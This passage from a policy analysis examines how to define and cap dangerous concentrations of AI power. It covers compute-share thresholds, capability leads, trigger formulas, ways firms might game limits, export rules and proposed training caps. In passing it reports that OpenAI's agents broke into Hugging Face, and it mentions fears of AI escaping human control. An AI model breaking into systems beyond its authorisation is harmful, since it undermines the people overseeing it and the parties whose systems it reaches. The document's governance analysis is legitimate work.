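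*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states. It considers how foreign governments might react if the United States acquired AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries did. It calls the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage deeply uncertain, but notes that governments may fear one anyway.

The conjunctive view gives a sensible answer in both extreme cases. The company with 95% of the AI in 2019 is below the capability floor. The six states are above it, and they have an enormous gap over other countries and their own citizens, though none over each other. The gap that matters is over the people who might resist rather than the nearest competitor, as with a chief executive inside a developer.

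Bostrom's easy bomb is a counterexample, because it would be dangerous even with no gap between actors. The best reply is that a danger threshold concerns one actor's control of AI, and the bomb would be dangerous because nobody controlled it. Governments still have to deal with both problems. A policy that narrows the gap by giving everyone a dangerous capability could replace the danger of one actor's control with the danger of a capability nobody controls.

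### How falling costs affect both

Gaps and floors both change as AI gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that every budget buys better AI than before, so the largest investors reach new levels of performance first. The paper adapts this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data.

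Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. A developer that can spend $1 billion has the capability now. One with $125 million gets it in three years, and a research group with $1 million gets it in about ten. By then, the large developer can train a model that would cost about $1 trillion today. All three have the dangerous capability, but the largest budget is still 1,000 times the smallest.

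In this example, only the large developer has the capability for three years. Pilz and colleagues see the time before a capability spreads as a chance to prepare defences. But a better model may not be enough to defend against a worse one. For example, a very capable protein-prediction AI might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

The value of a lead depends on the task. Once software can read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, spending more achieves little and smaller developers catch up. In financial trading, by contrast, a firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take the whole profit.

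### Leads that fade and leads that last

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when a spending lead stops mattering. It compares a frontier developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both. At the paper's growth rates, effective compute, which counts chips and algorithms together, grows about 3.8-fold a year on the fixed budget and 11.4-fold at the frontier.

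Let *P*(*C*) be the score that a model trained with effective compute *C* gets on some metric. Both developers start at *C*₀, and their compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year. The paper's term for a metric is "meek" if, for every *b* > *a* > 1,

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

If the gap does not disappear, the metric is "mighty". Every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit and the frontier developer just gets close to it sooner.

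An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, provided its growth is reasonably regular. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows steadily, so the ratio between the two developers' logarithms settles at a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference. If a metric grows like log log *C*, the gap between the developers therefore settles at a fixed size, and if it grows faster, the gap can keep widening.

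The same progress can look very different on two metrics. Fogelson and colleagues show this using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, assuming the two developers were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The table applies their formulas, which they present as a stylised illustration, not a forecast.

| Start of year | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks | Task length at which the frontier model succeeds half the time | Same length for the fixed-budget model |
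|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70% | 40% | 2.7 hours | 37 minutes |
| 2030 | 99% | 86% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| 2035 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 120,000 hours | 220 hours |

By 2035 the two models are almost equally good at one-hour tasks, but the frontier model can complete tasks more than 500 times as long as the other model can. An employer who needs only one-hour tasks could use either model, but a developer that wants AI to run a research programme for years would need the frontier model.

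Chess illustrates why the difference between relative share and absolute capability matters for power. Suppose a human champion has a playing strength of 1, a weak engine 100 and a strong engine 10,000, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. The weak engine beats the champion 99% of the time, nearly as often as the strong one does, but it loses 99% of its games against the strong engine. If AI contests work similarly, an actor needs only to reach a certain level of capability to overpower people without good AI, but needs a lead to overpower another AI developer.

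Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can only delay a rival's progress on capabilities with a natural limit. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, many developers on fixed budgets will eventually have dangerous models. This may take a long time, because the gap between developers on such capabilities grows before it shrinks, and secret algorithms could slow the smaller developer's progress. The result also doesn't cover contests in which the developer with the best model wins everything, however small its advantage.

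### When better algorithms outweigh a larger share

An actor with fewer chips than its rival can still have more effective compute if its algorithms are more efficient. Suppose a developer has 30% of the world's compute and its only rival has 70%. If the developer's algorithms get four times as much out of each chip as the rival's, the developer has 120 units of effective compute to the rival's 70, or 63% of the total.

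The advantage lasts only until the algorithms spread. If the rival learns enough to double its efficiency, the developer's share of effective compute falls to 46%. Once the rival has copied everything, the share returns to 30%. The share could fall even lower, because Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help most at large scale, where the rival has more chips.

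Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, so a fourfold advantage equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. Secrecy could make the advantage last longer, and developers now publish much less than they used to. In a longer version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

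### Which view each threshold takes

The table shows which view each proposed threshold takes and whether the actors in the two extreme cases would cross it.

| Threshold | View | Company with 95% of very weak AI | Six equal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of compute | Relative | Crosses it | Do not |
| Decisive capability lead | Relative | Does not | Do not |
| Sole possession of automated AI research | Both | Does not | Do not |
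| Majority of world output | Relative | Does not | Do not |
| Independence from human cooperation | Absolute | Does not | Cross it if machines also do the work of their soldiers and officials |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Both | Does not | Cross it if only a few people in each state can use the AI |

Holding a majority of compute is the only threshold that gives a false alarm about the company. Four of the six thresholds give no warning about the states, because they measure each state's position relative to the other five states but not to everyone else. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is absolute, as are legal limits set at a fixed number of operations.

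Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could defend a test network with one AI system and attack it with a series of stronger ones. If the damage jumps at a certain level of ability and then levels off, a floor describes the danger well. If it keeps growing with the attacker's lead, the gap matters more. Researchers could then improve both sides equally to see whether defence eventually wins, as the zero-day model predicts. Project Glasswing may provide real evidence, since later models will show whether the software its members repaired with Mythos can withstand a stronger attacker.

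Nobody can run such experiments on coups or wars, so governments will probably have to prepare for both kinds of danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees that states could give each other. A state could guarantee that its AI will not significantly change the balance of power, which addresses the concern about relative share. Or it could guarantee that its AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty or nuclear deterrents, even if the balance does change. A weaker state might accept the second guarantee from a rival far ahead of it, but only if it could check that the rival was complying.

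## How exact a danger line can be

The six thresholds gave different verdicts on a company with 95% of very weak AI and on six equally powerful states. Less extreme actors divide them too. Take four invented ones:

- A cloud company controls 55% of the world's operating compute, but its models are no better than its rivals'.
- A developer has 15% of the compute, a nine-month lead and the only AI that can do all the work of AI research.
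- A government can give orders to five rival developers, each with 12% of the compute. Their models are about as good as the best foreign ones, and none of the five has automated its research.
- The ruler of a small state has replaced its soldiers and police officers with machines that obey only the ruler. The state buys its AI abroad and has a tiny share of the world's compute and output.

| Threshold | Cloud company | Developer | Government | Small state |
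|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of compute | Crosses it | Does not | Crosses it, with 60% | Does not |
| Decisive capability lead | Does not | Possibly | Does not | Does not |
| Sole possession of automated AI research | Does not | Crosses it | Does not | Does not |
| Majority of world output | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Independence from human cooperation | Does not | Does not | Does not | Crosses it, but only for the use of force |
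| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Does not | Crosses it if only a few staff can use the AI | Crosses it if only a few officials can use the AI | Does not |

Each of the four actors crosses at least one of the six thresholds, but none crosses all six, so whether a regulator would act against them depends on how many thresholds it requires an actor to cross.

### Why the verdicts differ

The cloud company crosses only the compute threshold. With equally good models, it could run 1.2 times as many AI workers as everyone else combined. That advantage matters a great deal once AI can staff a police force, but not much before then. The company also may not direct those workers. If customers rent chips from it that make up 40% of the world's compute, the company itself uses only 15%, the same as the developer.

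The developer stays below the compute threshold, but better algorithms raise its share of effective compute. If all its rivals are nine months behind at the usual pace of algorithmic progress, each of its chips does the work of 2.3 of theirs, and its share is 29%. The share rises to 48% if automated research has doubled that pace, and to 68% if it has tripled it. It is much less clear whether the lead is decisive. Nine months would equal Kokotajlo's 30 years of ordinary progress only if progress were 40 times as fast as usual. Sole possession therefore gives an earlier warning than decisive advantage, but also more false alarms.

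The government's share depends on who counts as the actor. It is 60% if all five developers obey the government and 36% if two refuse, even though no chips have moved.

The small state's ruler is a danger mainly to the people who live there, which thresholds that compare an actor with the rest of the world don't measure. Stead and Hobbs would not count the case as extreme either, because they are concerned with lasting disempowerment of most people worldwide. They also point out that economic or military challenges from other countries have often brought down leaders, and this ruler is still exposed to those. The foreign company that supplies the AI might also be able to switch off the army.

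### One chip at a time

Anyone who defines the line by share of compute still has to explain why it is at 50% and not 49%. Suppose an actor with a thousand chips is harmless. One more chip surely wouldn't make it dangerous, and neither would the next. But if that were true of every added chip, an actor with every chip in the world would be harmless too.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains why it is hard to resolve. The conclusion is false, so the repeated step must be false somewhere, but in classical logic that means one particular chip turns a harmless actor into a dangerous one. A buffer zone between harmless and dangerous doesn't help. If regulators call everything from 40% to 50% a grey area, they need exact lines at both ends, and every further zone adds another line.

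The encyclopedia distinguishes cases that one method leaves unclear but another could settle from cases that no inquiry could settle. Many unclear cases about compute are of the first kind. For example, Google could replace Epoch AI's rough estimate of DeepMind's compute by publishing a figure. But even if every figure were public, people might still be unable to say whether an actor with 45% of compute "threatens" others' ability to resist, because the word has no exact meaning.

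Some numbers are still better than others. The encyclopedia suggests judging a stipulated exact meaning for a vague word by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of the word's ordinary use it preserves. At the end of 2025, a danger line at 5% of running compute would have covered four developers, and a court could still give orders to all of them. A line at 95% would exclude an actor with nine times as much compute as everyone else together. Both lines are clearly wrong, but 45% isn't clearly worse than 50%.

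U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about the same problem in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky had taxed the recording of mortgages for loans of 60 months or more but not for loans of 59 months, and the court struck the tax down as arbitrary. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He accepted that a line between extremes such as night and day or childhood and maturity looks arbitrary by itself, but said there has to be one and no logic can fix it exactly. He argued that courts should therefore accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Louis Brandeis added a long list of similar lines the court had upheld, including laws that required fire inspections for hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and washrooms in mines where 20 workers asked for one but not where 19 did.

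Holmes's argument is convincing about the exact position of a line. The majority wanted the distinction to have a reasonable relation to the purpose of the law, and that test is more useful for choosing what to measure. Defenders of a danger line at 50% of compute can use Holmes's argument to answer the complaint that 49% would do as well, but they still have to show that compute share has something to do with the power to overcome resistance.

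### Three reasons for choosing a number

The best reason for putting a line at a certain number is that something changes there. The clearest example is voting, where a shareholder with 50.1% of the votes wins every ballot that needs a simple majority, but one with 49.9% can lose. With compute, going from 49% to 51% of the world's total barely changes an actor's strength. The outcome jumps only if the larger side wins everything, and even then the jump comes at half only if the rest of the world is united against that actor.

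A number can also be useful because people can agree on it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who can't talk to each other make matching choices. They look for an option that stands out. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes him as saying that any key that both sides recognise as the key "becomes the key". Researchers have repeated his informal experiments many times since the 1990s, with similar results. Schelling thought the same principle worked in war, where a retreating army may hold at a river because both sides expect it to stop there.

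Half of the world's compute stands out as a threshold in a way that 47% doesn't. That could matter if several governments had to act together against a leader, since each would want to know when the others would act. But 50% could still be too high. If rivals were slow to pool their compute, a leader would become dangerous at a lower share, and governments waiting for 50% would all act too late.

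The third reason is ease of measurement. Governments that already regulate AI by compute mostly use a fixed number of training operations, which a developer can calculate for each model. The drawback is that more models cross a fixed line as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 operations, they expected 45 to 148, up from two. A line that moves with the frontier would capture a much steadier number of models. They expected about 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far.

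People who defend a number should say which reason they have in mind, because different evidence counts against each. Showing that nothing changes at 50% refutes the first reason but not the second. The most convenient number may have little to do with danger. A count of operations, for example, describes one model but not who controls it or what anyone else has.

### A number or a standard

Laws don't have to use numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts a speed limit, which is clear in most cases, with a rule against careless driving, which covers behaviour too varied for any one measurement. A 50% limit on compute would be like the speed limit, while a ban on controlling AI in a way that threatens other people's ability to resist would be like the careless driving rule. The ban could cover all four invented actors, which none of the thresholds does.

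*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two mainly by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Working out a good rule in advance takes a lot of work, which is easiest to justify when the rule will govern thousands of similar acts. Only a few organisations will ever come near a danger line, which would normally favour a standard. But judging each case afterwards would be too late here, because by the time a court found that a company could defy it, the company could ignore the ruling. Courts may also apply a vague criminal law only in clear cases, which would delay them further.

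Numerical thresholds have a different drawback. *Marry Me a Little*, an essay on precision in law, argues that sharp boundaries sacrifice some formal justice, the principle of treating like cases alike. In an example from Brandeis's opinion, an heir to $10,000 paid 3% under an Illinois inheritance tax and kept $9,700, while an heir to $10,001 paid 4% on the whole amount and kept $9,600.96, almost $100 less. A duty that grows with the quantity avoids this. For example, a developer might owe the public more disclosure with every percentage point of compute. But a court can't scale a break-up in the same way.

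It would probably work best to use a number to trigger an investigation and a broader standard to decide what to do next. Competition officials already do something similar when they presume that a large merger is harmful and let the companies argue otherwise. The cloud company could then show that its customers decide how most of its chips are used, and officials could ask the developer about its research even though it holds only 15% of the compute.

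### Acting before the danger level

Any number used as a warning has to be below the level at which the actor becomes dangerous, because governments need time to respond and the actor keeps growing while they do. If its share of the total grows by the same factor each year, the latest safe moment to start is at

trigger = danger level / (yearly relative growth)^(years needed to respond)

If the danger level is 50%, relative growth is 1.33 a year and a response takes two years, the trigger is 50% / 1.33², or about 28%. The growth figure comes from an illustration by Epoch AI, in which the leading developers quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20%, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. The table gives the trigger for other growth rates and response times.

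| Yearly relative growth | One year to respond | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| 1.33 | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |

The formula's result depends on what "relative" means. In Epoch AI's illustration, the world's total includes the leaders. If the actor's compute quadruples while everyone else's triples, the total more than triples, so the actor's share rises more slowly than if the total had only tripled. The trigger is then 1 / (1 + 1.33²), or 36%.

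Nobody knows the growth rate in advance. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, the company's compute would grow about 5.2-fold a year, which would lower the two-year trigger to about 17% if the world's total tripled each year. Growth can also speed up. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. Revenue doesn't measure compute directly, but companies use it to buy compute. If a government began to act at 28% and the company's share of the world's compute then started doubling every year, the government would have ten months instead of two years.

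A response may take longer than two years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its advertising business in January 2023 and got a remedy in September 2026. A response that slow would have to start at a share of about 18% if relative growth is 1.33. Old data adds to the delay. If officials' figures are eight months out of date, as Epoch AI's estimates of use were, a two-year response has to start when the published share is 23%.

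The trigger also depends on whether officials count compute owned or compute used. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest owners' combined share has grown by only about 7% a year. If one owner's share grew at that rate, the two-year trigger would be about 44%. Google's share is about a quarter, which is close to the 28% trigger but far below the 44% one.

The formula also works only for gradual growth. Two companies with 26% each could merge and hold 52% the next day, and the government in the third case goes from nothing to 60% on the day its developers agree to obey. Mergers and takeovers therefore need approval beforehand, whatever the companies' shares. For the small state, the formula has no growth rate to use, because nobody knows how quickly a ruler could stop needing soldiers.

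### Two kinds of mistake

A lower trigger stops more dangerous leaders in time but also leads to intervention against more harmless ones. If a needless intervention does harm *C* and a failure to act in time does harm *L*, intervening is worthwhile when the probability that the leader is becoming dangerous is higher than *C* / (*C* + *L*). This threshold is 25% if failing to act is three times as harmful as a needless intervention, and about 5% if it is 20 times as harmful.

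The usual argument for a low trigger is that *L* is enormous and may be permanent. A government that wrongly forces a company to sell its data centres can compensate the owners later, but one that waits until the company can ignore the order may never be able to correct its mistake. Sytsma's simulations also give some support to acting early, since strong measures taken late in an intelligence explosion usually only delayed the leader.

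But *C* can be large as well. If the cloud company is harmless, breaking it up could make computing more expensive for everyone who rents from it. Hadshar describes worse possibilities. Warnings about power grabs may give ambitious people ideas, or lead each actor to try to seize power because it expects the others to. Tighter government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from taking over but make it easier for officials to. A state that took charge of the cloud company's chips would have both an army and 55% of the world's compute. If a government would respond this way, the intervention could create the danger it was meant to prevent, and a low trigger would create that danger sooner.

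*C* depends on what happens at the trigger. Inspecting a harmless company wastes some of its time, which is a good reason to start with disclosure and inspection at a low share and keep forced sales for stronger evidence. Waiting for that evidence leaves less time for a forced sale, so officials would need the legal powers ready in advance.

### Staying under the line

A company that knows where the line is can take steps to stay below it. Under Kentucky's tax, a lender could have avoided paying by writing loans for 59 months. An AI company could leave some of its chips unused. Suppose the world has 16 million H100-equivalents running and one company runs 4.7 million of them, or 29%. If it switches off 400,000, its share falls to just under 28%, and it can switch them back on within days. Counting all the chips a company holds, whether or not they are running, would prevent this.

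A company could also stay below a danger line by splitting up. Two firms with 15% each are both far below a 28% line, even if the same person controls both. Regulators can add together everything under common control, but they first have to find that control, which may rest on a loan, a family tie or an AI system that both firms obey.

Relabelling is harder to stop because accountants already disagree in good faith about whose compute it is when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Epoch AI follows the developers' own accounts. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips, while OpenAI, until 2026, recorded a fifth of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. The choice of method can change an estimate by around 10% to 25%. A developer with 24% of the world's compute under one method could have 30% under the other, so it could move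 above or below a 28% line by rewriting a contract.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run can also be manipulated. If a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, the leading developer could exempt smaller rivals by training one enormous model, which would raise the threshold. Or it could keep its largest run secret, so that the threshold stays low and its rivals remain covered.

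Companies can game standards too. A company knows far more about its own systems than any official does, so it can argue that it couldn't defy a government if it tried. A test would be harder to dispute. Officials could order the company, without warning, to hand a block of chips to another user for a day, and see how long the handover took and whose permission the engineers asked for.

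## Caps on what one organisation may hold or train

A cap is a limit that an organisation may not exceed, unlike a trigger, which is a threshold at which officials investigate. A share cap limits the fraction of a total that one organisation may hold, such as 25% of the world's compute. An absolute cap is a fixed limit, such as 10^26 operations to train one model, regardless of what others hold.

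Share caps are meant to prevent concentration, and absolute caps are usually meant to prevent dangerous systems. Each is poorly suited to the other purpose. Four companies could each build AI capable of a catastrophe while staying within a 25% share cap, and an absolute cap on training would let one company own every AI chip in the world as long as it trained only small models.

A share cap also makes each company's limit depend on its rivals. Suppose a company has 25 of the world's 100 units of compute and the cap is 25%. It may add one unit for every three that others add, and must stop building if they stop. If a rival retires 20 units, the company's share rises to 31% although it has bought nothing, and lawmakers would have to decide whether it must sell chips. Enforcing the cap would also require knowing how much compute everyone else has, including foreign governments with little reason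 to report it, whereas an inspector can check an absolute cap from one company's records.

### The Diffusion Framework's limits on location

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on January 13, 2025, was the nearest thing to a share cap in American law. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 others could buy hardly any. The remaining countries had quotas. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that this group included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union.

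Large cloud companies from the first group could apply for a status that let them build data centres in the middle group without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to accept limits on where they put their chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, gives three:

- no more than 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the first group
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group
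- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so using the full allowance would have taken at least four countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in US export rules. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the United States should not "offshore this critical technology".

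These percentages are fractions of the company's own chips, so they don't limit its share of the world's. A company with 95% of the world's compute would have complied if it kept enough at home. The rule might have favoured the largest companies. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put 350,000 in Singapore by this route, while a cloud company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. The rule also gave a company that wanted to build more abroad a reason to buy more chips at home first.

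The rule also set a fixed quota for each country in the middle group, which could import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The limit doubled if the country's government gave the US government certain assurances. Companies that passed a security review for one country had a separate allowance there, which rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set this allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS was therefore using this cap to preserve a capability lead of roughly a year.

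The United States and its partners would have held that lead as a group. The rule would not have helped a government worried about domination by one company, and it would have made governments outside the group more dependent on American companies.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the Federal Register notice in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The government has since put more weight on promoting exports. Under a newer federal programme, groups of companies that sell complete packages of American AI abroad can get faster licence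 reviews and help with financing. The government presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American. This figure does not limit how much hardware one buyer may hold.

### A treaty that stops large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose absolute caps that would halt progress at the frontier. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their main fear is that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would work as follows:

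1. Governments find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
2. Owners move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free of both.
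4. Governments restrict research that would advance frontier AI or make violations harder to detect.
5. Members respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans at first, and could go on to disrupt the offending project.

The limits on chips and training support each other. An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in a little over a day, so inspectors would have to watch it constantly.

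Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would do a lot to prevent any developer from gaining a decisive lead or becoming the only one with automated research, because no developer could use training to get further ahead. It would do much less to reduce existing concentration. A company could hold 60% of the world's chips in monitored sites and use them to run models it already had. Companies could also keep using models that took more than 10^24 operations to train, but no newcomer could train a competitor on that scale. Today's leading developers might therefore face less competition than before.

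The treaty would also create a new centre of power. An executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members, and the treaty's members would decide whether other countries could join the council. Scher and colleagues defend a small council as more flexible. They mention extreme concentration of power among the risks of AI, but consider it less serious than extinction because it is survivable.

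### Aguirre's limits on training and speed

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10^27 operations, 1,000 times the treaty's limit on training. He would also cap the speed at which any system runs at 10^20 operations a second. Regulators could adjust both caps, and developers would have to report any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

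Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. Each chip could have a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also require a licence that covered only a certain amount of work, so a regulator could stop a model by refusing to renew the licence. Since few companies make such chips, Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance with the help of a handful of firms.

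The speed limit applies to each system, so one company could run several systems at the limit. The limit equals the peak output of about 50,000 H100s, and the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have run about 35 such systems. The effect on a company with a huge AI workforce would depend on how regulators define a system. Aguirre's definition includes connected networks and other software. If it covered all copies of a model that exchanged work, a company could not run a million of them as one organisation, but if each copy counted separately, the limit would hardly affect the company.

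A training cap would help rivals catch up in training compute. Suppose the cap is 10^27 operations, the leader has reached it, and a rival is at 10^26. If the rival's training compute triples every year, it reaches the cap in about two years, while the leader can't get further ahead by using more compute. But the developer with the better algorithms would still have the better model, so the cap would give every developer a stronger reason to automate its research and keep the results secret. Scher and colleagues would restrict that research, whereas Aguirre expects to rely on lower caps or other rules if better algorithms make the original caps useless.

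Licensed chips would be an effective check on a company that could otherwise ignore a court, because the state could stop the company's AI without any employee's cooperation. But whoever controlled the licences could switch off AI used by courts, opposition parties or other countries in the same way. Aguirre's plan would need to divide that authority, for example by requiring several governments to agree before anyone could refuse a licence.

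### Waiting periods for new models

Some 2026 proposals set a limit that depends on an event. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the pace at the frontier. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

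The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A fixed wait slows a company more when progress is faster. If each new model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait would cut the output of a company that otherwise finishes one every 120 days from three models a year to fewer than two. If automated research let the company finish one every 30 days, the same wait would cut its output from 12 a year to three, and a 14-day wait would cut it to about eight. Lawmakers could set the wait without predicting when research would accelerate, but they would have to define a new frontier model clearly enough that a company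 could not avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

The effect on concentration would depend on which models had to wait. If every developer had to wait 90 days, a leader three months ahead would stay three months ahead. If the wait applied only to models better than any existing one, a follower that matched the leader could use its model at once and catch up by as much as 90 days. This rule would slow whichever company was in front, which is close to what a share cap is meant to do.

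Foreign developers could gain in the same way. If American developers had to wait 90 days and Chinese ones did not, the current 93-day American lead in using new models for research would shrink to three days. Amodei's September essay therefore combined slower development, coordination with China and continued export controls.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to that essay, Karpf (2026) objected that the company proposing to slow down was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The suspicion is fair for a uniform wait, which would protect Anthropic's position. It is weaker for a wait that applies only to the leader, because Anthropic would bear most of the burden.

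### How fixed limits age

As spending on AI grows, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new standards of performance. The Diffusion Framework had controlled exports of closed models that used 10^26 operations or more, so most of that year's Claude models would not have been covered if the rule had survived with the same threshold.

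Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that regulation relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had not covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, even though it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change may affect it more than most of them.

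If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a model that needs *C* operations to train today will need only *L* operations after log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*) years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until it needs only 10^25 | Time until it needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
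| 9-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

The middle row is close to the recent pace of algorithmic progress, and the last row is twice that pace. The treaty's cap of 10^24 would delay such a model by only about two years at the doubled pace, but by more than 11 years if restrictions on research slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year. The ban on research may therefore matter more in the long run than the cap on training. The real delays could be longer than those in the table, because many improvements work best in large training runs.

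backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, since small secret projects might soon be dangerous. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. That is 100 times the treaty's cap, so the treaty would still stop a developer from building such a model. Aguirre's initial cap is ten times too high to stop it.

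Companies can also shift compute from initial training to later stages. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws assumed better AI would come from larger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering. A cap on training alone does not limit this reasoning, because it uses compute after training, but Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses part of the problem.

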